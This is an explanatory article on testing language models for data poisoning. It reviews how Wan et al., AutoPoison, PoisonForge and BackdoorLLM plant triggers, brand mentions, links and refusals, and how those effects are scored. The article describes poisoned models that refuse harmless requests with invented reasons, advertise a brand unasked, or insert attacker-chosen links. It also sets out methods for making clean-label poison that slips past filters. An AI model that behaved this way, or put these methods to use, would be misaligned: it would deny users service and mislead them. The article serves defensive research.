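# Automated testing of language models for data poisoning

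## What a poisoning test is and how it is scored

Data poisoning means changing a machine learning model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data. Language models are vulnerable to it because most of their training text comes from strangers, through web pages, public datasets, users' requests and hired annotators' ratings. A poisoning test is a controlled version of the attack, in which a researcher plants a small number of altered examples in a training set, trains a model on it, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Defenders run these tests to find out how much poisoned data a training method can tolerate and whether a filter or an audit would have caught it.

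### Where outside data enters training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers then train it on a far smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. This stage is called instruction tuning. In preference training, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

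Outside data enters at every stage of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Developers scrape this text from wherever they can, and nobody can read it all. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a person who buys one of the listed domains can replace the page at that address. The publisher can guard against this by releasing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that the downloader checks against each file. The hashes reveal whether a page has changed since the publisher recorded it, but not whether it was already poisoned.

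Developers often pool data from outside contributors for instruction tuning. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. A Google model's tuning set merged more than a thousand open-source datasets, and OpenAI's InstructGPT learned partly from prompts that users had typed into the company's website. Preference training needs many human raters, some of whom may be hostile.

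### What the attacker can and cannot do

A test needs a threat model, a statement of what the imagined attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training examples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard poisoning tests for instruction tuning, assumes an attacker who cannot change the starting model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data, or the hidden instructions that a deployed model receives. An attacker who tampers with the training procedure and then hands over a finished model is carrying out model poisoning, which calls for different defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that current work on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes the attacker controls training data alone.

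This attacker looks modest, but many papers assume that the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use and can rehearse the attack on it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found this assumption in many of the 65 papers they reviewed for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. A real attacker who uploads a dataset and waits may not know the training procedure.

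Attackers also differ in when they want the planted behaviour to appear. A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains its trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or style. Trigger-free poisoning needs no such cue. For example, the task-level poisoning that Sun and colleagues study makes the behaviour appear for every user who requests one kind of task, such as writing a poem. Fendley and colleagues classify this as an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the test input unchanged. Testers will almost never set off a backdoor with an ordinary prompt, since they don't know the trigger, but they can find trigger-free poisoning if they happen to try the right task and recognise the behaviour as odd.

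Two planted behaviours recur in the literature. Content injection makes a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a brand. An over-refusal attack makes it refuse harmless requests. Either can work with or without a trigger.

### The test loop and its price

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a few bad examples could make a model recommend a certain brand of kettle. The tester first defines the target behaviour precisely enough to count it, here as the brand's name appearing in an answer about kitchen equipment. Researchers once wrote or searched for poisoned examples by hand, but since *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023), a language model, called the oracle model, can write them in bulk. The tester mixes a stated number of these examples into ordinary training data and trains the model. The tester also trains a second model in the same way on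 the same data without the poisoned examples. Both models then answer the same test prompts, and the tester compares how many of each model's answers name the brand.

Poisoned examples can be dirty-label or clean-label. A dirty-label example has a wrong answer, such as a negative review marked as positive. A clean-label example has a correct answer, or at least one that is fluent and responds to the instruction, so a person checking the data would probably accept it.

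A tester can state the poison budget as a count or as a share. The standard setting in *PoisonForge* adds ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, so the budget is ten by count and about 1% by share of examples. By share of tokens it is 1.8%, roughly 3,000 out of 171,000, because the poisoned responses are longer than the average example. In a set of 100,000 examples, the same ten would make up only 0.01%. Until experiments show whether the effect depends on the count or the share, a result stated only as a percentage is little help in predicting the effect on larger datasets.

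A poisoning test examines the training process, whereas testing with hostile prompts examines a finished model. An attacker using prompts has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access. The model is fixed, each new attempt takes one more query, and an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. In a poisoning test, any change to the poison, the budget or the clean data means training again. Sun and colleagues made about 550 training runs, each taking about 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, for a total of some 275 processor-hours. Their models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the training set had about a thousand examples. Nobody repeats the pretraining of a frontier model 550 times, so the evidence comes mostly from small models or from short final stages of training.

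Sun and colleagues kept the bill down with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, a layer with weight matrix θ₀ and input x gives the output

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

Here θ₀ has k rows and d columns and never changes. θ_A reduces the input to r numbers, and θ_B maps those to k numbers. A small r keeps the number of trainable values small. For a square layer with k = d = 4,096 and the rank of 64 that Sun and colleagues used, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 524,000, or one thirty-second as many. Training normally starts with θ_B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

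Using LoRA as a shortcut for full fine-tuning can change the test result. In *PoisonForge* the planted content appeared in an average of 43.1% of targeted outputs after LoRA training, but only 4.7% after full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA confines the updates to few dimensions, where the poison keeps more of its relative influence. The gap may also be due to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which was ten times higher in the LoRA runs. Wan and colleagues had found that cutting the rate tenfold reduced one poison's success from 92.8% to 29.9%. For backdoors, LoRA may be the more resistant method. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that LoRA held up better than full fine-tuning against a range of triggered attacks. Against one that used several triggers, accuracy was 89.1% with LoRA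 and 82.9% (±6.8 points) with full fine-tuning. A poisoning score therefore depends on the training method and settings as much as on the model, and a developer who plans full fine-tuning learns rather little from a LoRA test.

### Success, stealth and preserved ability

A developer's routine checks would catch an attack that works but badly damages the model's performance, or one that shows up in every answer. A test therefore has to measure whether the planted behaviour appears, whether anything reveals the attack, and whether the model still performs its normal tasks well.

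The attack success rate (ASR) covers the first of these. Let S be 1 if an output shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then ASR is the average of S over targeted prompts, and the spillover rate is the average of the same S over untargeted ones:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(f(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{spillover} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S\big(f(z_j)\big)$$

where f is the poisoned model, the x's are n targeted prompts and the z's are m untargeted ones. The attacker wants ASR near 1 and spillover near 0. Much hangs on how the tester computes S. Sun and colleagues search the output for the planted word, which is cheap and repeatable but misses "Guatemalan" when the word is "Guatemala", so their success figures may run low. A refusal or an insult has no fixed wording and needs a judge, human or machine; Fendley and colleagues accordingly let S take any value from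 0 to 1.

Stealth is a less precise term. Fendley and colleagues complain that some researchers use it for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that takes up little of the data. It helps to consider stealth in the training data separately from stealth in the trained model. For the data, testers often report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent text has low perplexity, so a simple filter will miss a poisoned response that scores like its neighbours. For the model, the measure is spillover. Sun and colleagues use 500 untargeted prompts, so if each is run once, one stray mention changes the spillover rate by 0.2 percentage points.

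To measure preserved ability, testers run ordinary benchmarks or check accuracy on clean inputs. An unchanged score favours the attacker, because the model would have passed the developer's usual evaluation. Some studies also test persistence by measuring ASR again after an intervention, such as further training on clean data or a defence.

None of these numbers means much without a clean-trained model beside it. The figures below are invented.

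| Behaviour in the answers | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Shift due to poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a famous phone brand | 60% | 61% | 64% | 3 points |
| Names an obscure phone brand | 0% | 0% | 31% | 31 points |
| Declines harmless medical questions | 1% | 19% | 22% | 3 points |

A poisoned model should be compared with a model trained on clean data, not with the model as it stood before training. The famous brand has the highest raw success rate, 64%, but the clean model names it only 3 points less often. With 500 prompts per model, that gap is about one standard error, so the poison may have had no effect. The poison's real success is with the obscure brand. Refusals rose from 1% before training to 22% after, but the ordinary data caused nearly all of the increase. Sun and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the poisoned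 model to answer untargeted tasks about as well as a clean-trained model. Their benchmark comparison, however, uses the original model as the baseline, which mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of fine-tuning.

In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the poison was meant to make a model answer badly whenever a trigger phrase appeared. When only two training tasks were poisoned, the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points on the same inputs, because swapping the phrase into a text can make the reference answer wrong. The poison therefore accounted for 2.5 points of the 10.6-point drop.

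### The 2023 experiments of Wan and colleagues

A study by Wan and colleagues set the pattern for much of the later work. They used Tk-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they tried to make the model treat a trigger phrase, the name of a film character, as praise. They added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of the ten sentiment and toxicity datasets used for training, then tested the model on thirteen classification tasks absent from training. Every test input was negative and contained the trigger; the score was the share the model labelled positive.

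Wan and colleagues reached a misclassification rate of 92.8% with 100 dirty-label examples. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. The figure of 100 became the headline, but training used only roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data, twice the share in the standard *PoisonForge* test. The new finding in 2023 was that poisoning a handful of training tasks changed the model's behaviour on tasks it had never trained on.

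A harder version of the test used poison meant to break any task, with 756 training tasks and 119 held-out ones. The variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Five examples per task did nearly as well as the larger doses, with an average drop of 38.8 points. Results also varied between training runs. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop was 43.5 points in one run and 8.0 in another, while with 36 tasks every run landed between 42.9 and 46.0. A tester who trained only once with 18 tasks could have reported either severe damage or very little, so a careful test repeats its runs, which again multiplies the amount of training.

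Wan and colleagues also reported that larger models were easier to poison, a finding that later writers often repeat. This was true in the praise experiment, where the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as often as the 770-million one. Above 3 billion parameters, the rate was already near its ceiling. But in the any-task experiment, the smallest model lost more on average (36.9 points) than the 11-billion one (25.0). These results suggest that the effect of size depends on what the attacker is trying to plant.

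Their defences were moderately effective but lowered accuracy. One filter ranked the training examples by loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the given answer, and deleted those with the highest loss. This relies on poison being wrong or unusual, as dirty-label poison is. With a model trained for two epochs (passes through the data), deleting 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison. After retraining, misclassification fell to 35.2% and accuracy dropped by 3.0%. By six epochs the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required deleting 53.2% of the training set. Stopping training after two epochs, with no filter, cut the attack's success to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5%, while the tenfold cut in learning rate lowered it by 8.0%. A developer does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data, and these defences lower accuracy either way.

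## Planting a brand name in a model's answers with AutoPoison

The loss filter in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* worked because many of the poisoned examples had wrong answers. Shu et al. tested poisoned examples without that weakness, using an automated pipeline called AutoPoison. A language model writes every poisoned response, so the response is fluent and still addresses the question. The imagined attacker wants the trained model to keep working while advertising something. In the main test, the attacker plants the name of the fast-food chain McDonald's.

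The attacker can add examples to an instruction-tuning dataset but has no access to the model later trained on it. The attack uses no trigger. Its poisoned examples cover randomly chosen instructions, and the attacker hopes the brand will appear in answers to questions of any kind.

### From a clean pair to a poisoned one

An instruction-tuning example is a pair X = {p, r}, where p is the instruction and r the response. The attacker starts from a clean pair and puts a short steering text in front of the instruction, asking for an answer that mentions the brand. The attacker then sends this longer request to the oracle model, which was GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI in the main tests, and receives a new response. Finally the attacker throws the steering text away and stores the new response beside the original instruction. With c for the steering text and ⊕ for joining two texts, the steps are

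$$p_{adv} = c \oplus p, \qquad r_{adv} = \mathcal{O}(p_{adv}), \qquad X_{adv} = \{p,\; r_{adv}\}$$

where O is the oracle. In the paper's illustration, p asks for three dinner-party ideas, and the oracle's answer begins with a party themed on the restaurant chain. The stored example pairs that answer with the plain question about dinner parties.

Because the attacker drops the steering text, the model trains on ordinary questions paired with answers that bring up the brand unasked, and it learns to do the same. If the attacker kept the text, training would teach the model to name the brand when a user asks for it, which any competent model already does.

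A reviewer who reads a single poisoned example sees a sensible question and a relevant answer that names a company, as many clean answers do. Counting company names across the whole dataset might reveal the attack, because even at the smallest budget in the study, 520 of the 52,000 responses come from an oracle that the attacker told to name the same chain. Shu et al. did not test this or any other filter and left defences to later work.

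The pipeline does not check the oracle's output. Some responses may ignore the steering text, and Shu et al. suggest that filtering them out would make the attack stronger. Sun and colleagues later added such a check to *PoisonForge*, where a second model scores how naturally each mention fits and the generator revises its response accordingly.

### The setup and the hand-written comparison

Shu et al. poisoned three sizes of OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformer), a family of open models from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The training set had 52,000 English instructions with responses from GPT-4. They copied their training settings unchanged from Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuned model, and trained for three epochs in batches of 128.

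The researchers drew a random pool of 5,200 examples from the 52,000 in the training set and produced a poisoned version of each. They tested budgets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the training set, using the poisoned versions of 520, 1,040, 2,600 and 5,200 examples and leaving the rest clean. Every model therefore trained on the same instructions, and only the responses differed. This is a cleaner comparison than adding poisoned examples to the clean data, which would also change the size of the training set. But because the size never varied, the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set drives the effect.

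Even the smallest budget, 1%, gives the attacker a lot of poisoned data. An average batch of 128 contains about 1.3 poisoned examples, and roughly 72% of batches contain at least one, so the model trains on the brand name in most updates. Wan and colleagues' praise experiment and the standard *PoisonForge* test used fewer poisoned examples, although their training sets were much smaller.

Shu et al. tested the models on databricks-dolly-15k, a separate collection of 15,011 instructions with human-written responses. Its mix of tasks differs from that of the machine-written training set. If a model names the brand here, the poisoning also affects its answers to questions from a different source. This test is closer to use after release than a test on held-out examples from the training set.

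No earlier attack had the same aim, so the AutoPoison paper uses a hand-written baseline for comparison. This baseline inserts a two-word phrase containing the brand at a random position in the clean response, which GPT-4 wrote, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The main experiments took 48 trained models, 16 of each size, including those for the refusal attack. Training and evaluating one model took 6.5 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest size, 8.5 hours on one for the middle size, and 14 hours on two for the largest. The total was almost 700 processor-hours, so most poisoning budgets were tested with few runs. A separate check repeated runs with three random draws from the pool and plotted the spread. At 10%, these draws all contain the same 5,200 examples, so the check cannot measure how much the choice of poisoned examples matters at that budget.

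### Is machine-written poison easier to learn?

Shu et al. give a reason for expecting the oracle's text to work better than hand-edited text. Instruction tuning adjusts the weights to make each training response more probable, by lowering the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q\,(r_t \mid p,\, r_{<t})$$

where q is the model's probability for token r_t, given the instruction and the tokens before it, and T is the length of the response. Text from a language model tends to have low entropy, which here means that each token is fairly predictable from what precedes it. The model being trained already gives such text a decent probability. Small changes to the weights are then enough to make it likely, and small changes should leave the model's other abilities alone.

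Perplexity, the exponential of the loss L, measures this. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Shu et al. measured perplexity with Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model that they did not otherwise use in the experiment. They also measured coherence, which is the similarity between numerical representations of the instruction and the response. Their third metric, MAUVE, compares a whole set of responses with the original set and gives 1.00 for a perfect match.

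| Responses in the 5,200-example pool | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Coherence with the instruction | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (GPT-4) | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written brand insertion | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| AutoPoison brand insertion | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

AutoPoison's text is much more fluent than the hand-written baseline, as expected from the low-entropy argument, but less fluent than the clean data, which a language model also wrote. The argument can therefore explain why AutoPoison might work better than hand insertion, but it is not a reason to expect a model to learn the poison more readily than the clean examples.

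The hand-insertion baseline does better on the other two measures because it changes only one phrase in an otherwise good answer. The oracle writes a new answer directed towards the brand, so it addresses the question less closely. A filter that looks for low coherence would therefore have a better chance against AutoPoison than against hand insertion, while a perplexity filter would do better against hand insertion. But these scores are averages over the whole pool, so they do not show how far the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap. The number of poisoned examples a filter catches depends on that overlap.

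Grading by a language model would have been little help in detecting the brand-naming answers. Shu et al. had the oracle, GPT-3.5-turbo, answer the questions in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a strong model grades out of ten. It answered them once normally and once with the steering text. GPT-4 gave the normal answers an average of 8.07 and the brand-naming ones 7.95, a small gap compared with the standard deviation of about 3 within each group. GPT-3.5-turbo, grading its own answers, gave averages of 8.93 and 8.29.

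The comparison with hand insertion also doesn't prove the low-entropy explanation, because the two kinds of poison differ in more than fluency. The oracle makes the brand relevant to the subject, for example as a party theme or a place to eat on a trip, so a model can learn where a mention belongs. A model trained on phrases inserted at random positions may never reach a point in a sentence where the brand is the natural next word. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need fluent poison that places the brand arbitrarily, which the study did not include.

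### How often the brand appeared

Shu et al. measure success by keyphrase occurrence, the percentage of test responses that contain the brand's name. A response that repeats the name counts once. Every test prompt is a target, so this is an attack success rate over all prompts, and there is no spillover rate.

Both kinds of poison raised the rate, more so at higher budgets, and AutoPoison raised it more than hand insertion did. Shu et al. give the values only as points on a graph whose vertical axis is marked up to 6%, so the strongest result is around a few responses in a hundred. A rate of 6% would be about 900 of the 15,011 responses. With that many test prompts, the standard error on a rate of 2% is about 0.1 percentage points, so small shifts are detectable, but variation between training runs is a larger concern.

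A few per cent is less than the poisoned share of the training data at the top budget, which was one response in ten. This may be partly because Shu et al. used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the single most probable next token. If a model has learned to mention the brand with a probability of 10% on every question, greedy decoding will almost never show it, because leaving the brand out is always more likely. Chat products often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and the same poisoned model might name the brand more often under that setting. Sampling several answers to each question would therefore give a defender a better chance of finding planted content.

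Some of the poisoned answers that Shu et al. print look much more suspicious than others. Asked to explain a common type of web interface, a poisoned model gave a normal explanation and listed McDonald's among the companies that use it, which few readers would question. Asked about hot-spring villages in Japan, it suggested a quick bite at McDonald's while there. Asked for Sweden's best-known companies, it put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Shu et al. say that a user could hardly tell anything was wrong, which seems right for the first answer but not the last. They base this claim on such examples and report no trial with human readers.

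String matching ignores what a response says about the brand. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model said that McDonald's is a terrible chain, and this counted as a success even though the attacker was trying to promote McDonald's. If the attacker's aim is promotion, the published rates are too high because they include hostile and irrelevant mentions, which the paper does not count separately.

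### Larger models, newer models and a weaker oracle

Among the three OPT models, the larger ones named the brand more often. Shu et al. attribute this to the larger models' better language modelling and generalisation, and the result is consistent with Wan and colleagues' praise experiment. But three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. In the refusal version of AutoPoison, the middle-sized model learned the behaviour fastest. *POISONBENCH* (2024), a set of tests on poisoned preference data, found that the effect of size differed between model families.

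Shu et al. also compared models of roughly the same size. They ran the content-injection test on Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, two generations of a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the results with those of OPT-6.7B. At budgets up to 5%, Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B named the brand at similar rates, and Llama-2-7B did so less often. The values again appear only on a graph, with an axis marked to 6%. The study does not investigate why Llama-2-7B was harder to poison than Llama-7B at these budgets.

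These results do not show that the problem fades as models improve, because the results for model size and model generation point in opposite directions. Each also comes from a handful of models that were current in 2023, and OPT was weak even then. The later tests by Sun and colleagues cover newer models and are better evidence about today's.

AutoPoison also worked with a weaker oracle. Shu et al. replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-2-chat-13B, an openly available model with 13 billion parameters, and its responses had a comparable effect when used to poison OPT-1.3B at a budget of 5%. Even in 2023, therefore, an attacker did not need a commercial service, and a provider could not have stopped the attack by refusing such requests.

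A local oracle makes the test easier to repeat. The study's repository includes the 5,200 brand-naming responses that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote in April 2023, but Shu et al. warn there that the updated service may not reproduce them. Someone who repeats the experiment with fresh responses from a commercial service is therefore running a slightly different test. Using stored responses or a fixed open model avoids this. Shu et al. also note in the repository that they had tried the code only on OPT models and that Llama support was still in progress.

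### Rare names, invented names and links

A clean model already mentions McDonald's now and then, which makes the name harder to test with. Shu et al. therefore tried three more targets on the 350-million-parameter model at a poisoning budget of 5%. The first was the name of an Italian restaurant, which rarely occurs in pretraining text but has a meaning that is easy to guess. The second was an invented brand name that could mean several things. The third was a link to a YouTube video.

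All three attacks worked, and the invented brand appeared most often. The graph shows the number of responses on an axis marked up to 200, which is 1.3% of the test set. Shu et al. used raw counts because hand insertion gave results so close to the clean model's that percentages would have hidden the difference.

"On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning" does not explain why the invented brand appeared in more answers than McDonald's did. This may be because the model has no earlier associations with the invented name to unlearn. It has learned to associate McDonald's with hamburgers, which are irrelevant to most questions, whereas a name without a settled meaning can fit into any answer. An ambiguous name may also have been easier for the oracle to fit into unrelated answers, in which case the difference comes from the poisoned data, not the model. Either way, a developer who tests only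 with a famous brand could underestimate how easily a model takes up an unknown one. The unknown brand should be easier to detect, though, since a clean model would almost never produce it.

The link is the most surprising result and probably the most worrying. A web address is long, and one wrong character makes it useless. The count included only exact copies, yet a model with 350 million parameters learned to reproduce it. In some sample answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter model fitted the link to the question, describing it as a helpful video for someone planning a date and as a recipe for someone making cream. In another, it put the link in the middle of a sentence about a singer's first album, where it made little sense. Shu et al. suggest that the pretraining data contained enough similar links for the model to learn roughly what they are for.

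A brand name in an answer is an advertisement that the user can ignore, but a link takes the user to a page that the attacker controls. Shu et al. compare this to search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a website to rank higher in search results. They also mention, but did not test, the risk that a poisoned code assistant could refer programmers to malicious scripts.

### What happened to the models' other abilities

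Shu et al. looked for side effects by applying the same three text measures to the models' answers on the test set. The figures below compare a clean model with one trained at the 10% AutoPoison budget, where any damage should be greatest.

| Model | Perplexity, clean → poisoned | Coherence, clean → poisoned | MAUVE, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 3.78 → 4.15 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
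| OPT-1.3B | 2.91 → 3.18 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.55 → 2.78 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.81 → 0.81 |

Coherence hardly changed, and MAUVE stayed level or rose. Perplexity rose by 9% to 10% in all three models, a small but consistent change. At lower poisoning rates the pattern is less regular. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2.94 with 1% poison, 3.15 with 2%, 2.97 with 5% and 3.18 with 10%, so runs seem to differ by about 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the amount of poison. A developer who saw a perplexity of 3.18 could not treat it as a warning sign without several clean runs for comparison.

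Shu et al. also ran standard benchmarks on OPT-1.3B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out true statements, the clean model scored 0.252 (±0.015) on the stricter of two measures, and the model poisoned at the 10% AutoPoison budget scored 0.263 (±0.015). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the clean model averaged 25.39% accuracy and the poisoned model 25.36%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 graded the clean model's answers at 2.03 out of ten and the poisoned model's at 2.14.

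Shu et al. take these results to mean that the attack does no noticeable harm. The MMLU result doesn't support this, because the clean model already did no better than random guessing, which scores 25% on four-option questions, so poisoning could not lower its score. The MT-Bench grades had little more room to fall. A fair test of preserved ability would use a model that does well on the benchmark before poisoning. The text measures on OPT-6.7B are better evidence that the poisoned models still wrote normally, but they compare style and topic, and an answer that lists McDonald's as a Swedish company can score well on both.

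## Making a model refuse harmless requests with AutoPoison

Unlike unprompted advertising for a restaurant chain, refusal is sometimes what developers want from a model. Models decline to help with bomb-making, and they decline tasks they cannot do, such as describing a photo when they only read text. In the second AutoPoison attack, Shu et al. tried to extend this behaviour to questions the model should answer. The test therefore measures whether a few poisoned examples can shift the boundary that ordinary training has set between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

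Unpoisoned models also sometimes refuse harmless requests. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a recipe for a cake that could "explode with flavour", which a model may refuse because of its wording. The paper's method searches automatically for harmless prompts that already trained models refuse, which measures over-refusal but does not test for poisoning. Llama 3.1-8B trained on 3,000 such prompts with suitable responses over-refused up to 29.85% less often than models trained on the next-best dataset, so a few thousand examples can make a model more willing to answer.

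Some researchers call an over-refusal attack "denial of service" because users lose the service. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, instead use the term for poisoning that makes a model keep writing until it reaches its output limit. One poisoned example was enough to make GPT-4o do this. A test that counts refusals would miss this attack.

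### What counts as a refusal

The pipeline is the same as for the brand name, except that the steering text is a request for the oracle to give reasons not to answer. Each stored example pairs an ordinary question with a refusal written for that question. The hand-written baseline instead gives every poisoned instruction the same one-sentence apology, which Shu et al. modelled on refusals already in the training data.

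Refusals are harder to count than brand names. A model may apologise, say it cannot answer, and then answer anyway, or it may refuse without giving a reason, which a user would probably find odd. The imagined attacker wants refusals that look reasonable, so Shu et al. count only "informative refusals", which decline the request and explain why. They use GPT-3.5-turbo to classify each response as a refusal with reasons, a refusal without reasons, an answer, or none of these. Shu et al. checked the labels by hand and say that the labels largely matched their own judgements, but they give no agreement rate and suggest a wider study with human judges.

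To save on some 15,000 calls to the judge per model, Shu et al. send it only responses that contain a stock phrase in which the assistant refers to itself as an AI. Every refusal in the training data contains this phrase, but a poisoned model could refuse in other words, and the count would omit those refusals. For the hand-written baseline, they also remove exact copies of the planted apology.

### How the two kinds of poison performed

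As the amount of hand-written poison rose, the models gave fewer informative refusals. They may not have refused less often overall, because the planted apology gives no specific reason. If a model learned to give that apology, the measure wouldn't count those refusals.

The text-quality scores suggest that this happened. With 10% hand-written poison, the coherence of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The apology scored only 0.04 against the training instructions. If it scored about the same against the test questions, and the other answers stayed as coherent as before, roughly one answer in eight was the apology. This estimate is crude, but that many refusals would be a serious loss of service, and they show up as a decline in the informative-refusal count. A defender should report all refusals of harmless requests, with the informative ones as a subset.

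AutoPoison's refusals carried over to questions the models had not seen in training. One model refused to name the largest US state, citing a lack of real-time information. The same model refused to help with a broken air conditioner, citing a lack of access to the device, and advised calling a technician. A clean model answered both questions. Shu et al. say the reasons would convince users, which is plausible for the air conditioner but hardly for the size of a state. They did not ask any users, and they chose their printed examples from responses the judge had already accepted as informative.

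The middle-sized model, OPT-1.3B, learned to refuse fastest, whereas the larger models were more susceptible in the brand test. A developer therefore cannot use a brand test to predict which model size will be easiest to push into refusing. Shu et al. do not explain the difference.

Shu et al. also found that the oracle's refusals had a stronger effect on the trained model when the prompt gave the oracle a cautious role to play. A weak result with one wording of the prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model resists the attack, and a tester who compares two models should train both on the same stored refusals.

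### Normal examples in an abnormal set

Shu et al. applied their three text measures to the pool of 5,200 poisoned responses, before any training.

| Responses in the pool | Perplexity | Coherence with the instruction | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (GPT-4) | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| One fixed apology | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| AutoPoison refusals | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The AutoPoison refusals have lower perplexity than the clean data, so a filter that deletes the responses with the highest perplexity would, on average, delete clean ones first. Filtering by coherence doesn't help either, presumably because a refusal written for a question mentions the question's subject.

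MAUVE gives a different result because it compares how often each kind of text occurs in two whole collections, and its score falls towards 0 as the collections diverge. A thousand polite refusals in a row would be abnormal, even though one among a thousand answers is normal. The score is 0.34 because the responses, which individually read like ordinary assistant text, look little like the data they replaced when taken as a set.

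This result is of limited use to a developer, because the 0.34 is for the poisoned responses alone and a developer receives them mixed with clean ones. At the 1% budget, the other 99% of the dataset is unchanged, so a score for the whole dataset would barely change. The developer also has no clean copy to compare it with. Comparing each contributor's examples with everyone else's would be more practical. A contributor who sent only refusals would be easy to spot, though an attacker could hide refusals among good examples. Counting refusals across the dataset is simpler, but a 1% budget raises their share by at most one percentage point, which may be within the normal variation between datasets.

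Checking examples one at a time can still work if the check measures helpfulness rather than fluency. GPT-4 graded the oracle's normal answers to the MT-Bench questions at 8.07 out of ten on average and its refusals at 4.36. The brand-naming answers scored almost as high as the normal ones. Shu et al. still call the refusals stealthy, because grades also vary widely among clean answers, with a standard deviation of about 3. I think a defender can be more hopeful, since the gap is larger than one standard deviation and the grader was only asked about general quality.

 

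A narrower question, such as whether a text-only assistant could have answered, would probably separate the two groups better, but Shu et al. did not try one.

After training, the text measures reveal only the crude attack. With 10% poison, the MAUVE score of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 0.81 to 0.59 for the fixed apology, but only to 0.80 for AutoPoison's refusals. Coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.65. A developer who monitors these scores could easily miss a model that has started refusing harmless questions.

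### Later tests of planted refusals

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make commercial models refuse harmless requests. After training on ten poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe test prompts and GPT-4o only 2.3%. With 20 examples and a trigger in the prompt, the rates were 77.8% and 12.5%. The paper's introduction describes the 78% as a universal refusal rate, but it applies only when the trigger is present. The attacker also runs the fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence of how ten poisoned examples would affect a model if hidden in someone else's large dataset.

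Triggered refusals also work well on open models. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained four models to give a fixed refusal message, using five trigger designs on each. Without the trigger, the poisoned models refused at most 3.5% of prompts. With it, they refused more than 80% in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the three exceptions all used the same trigger design. These backdoors were fairly easy to remove. On Llama-2-7B, further fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 38%, and the best defence, CleanGen, cut it to 0.09%. CleanGen was less effective against backdoors that made the same model comply with harmful requests, leaving a success rate of 42%.

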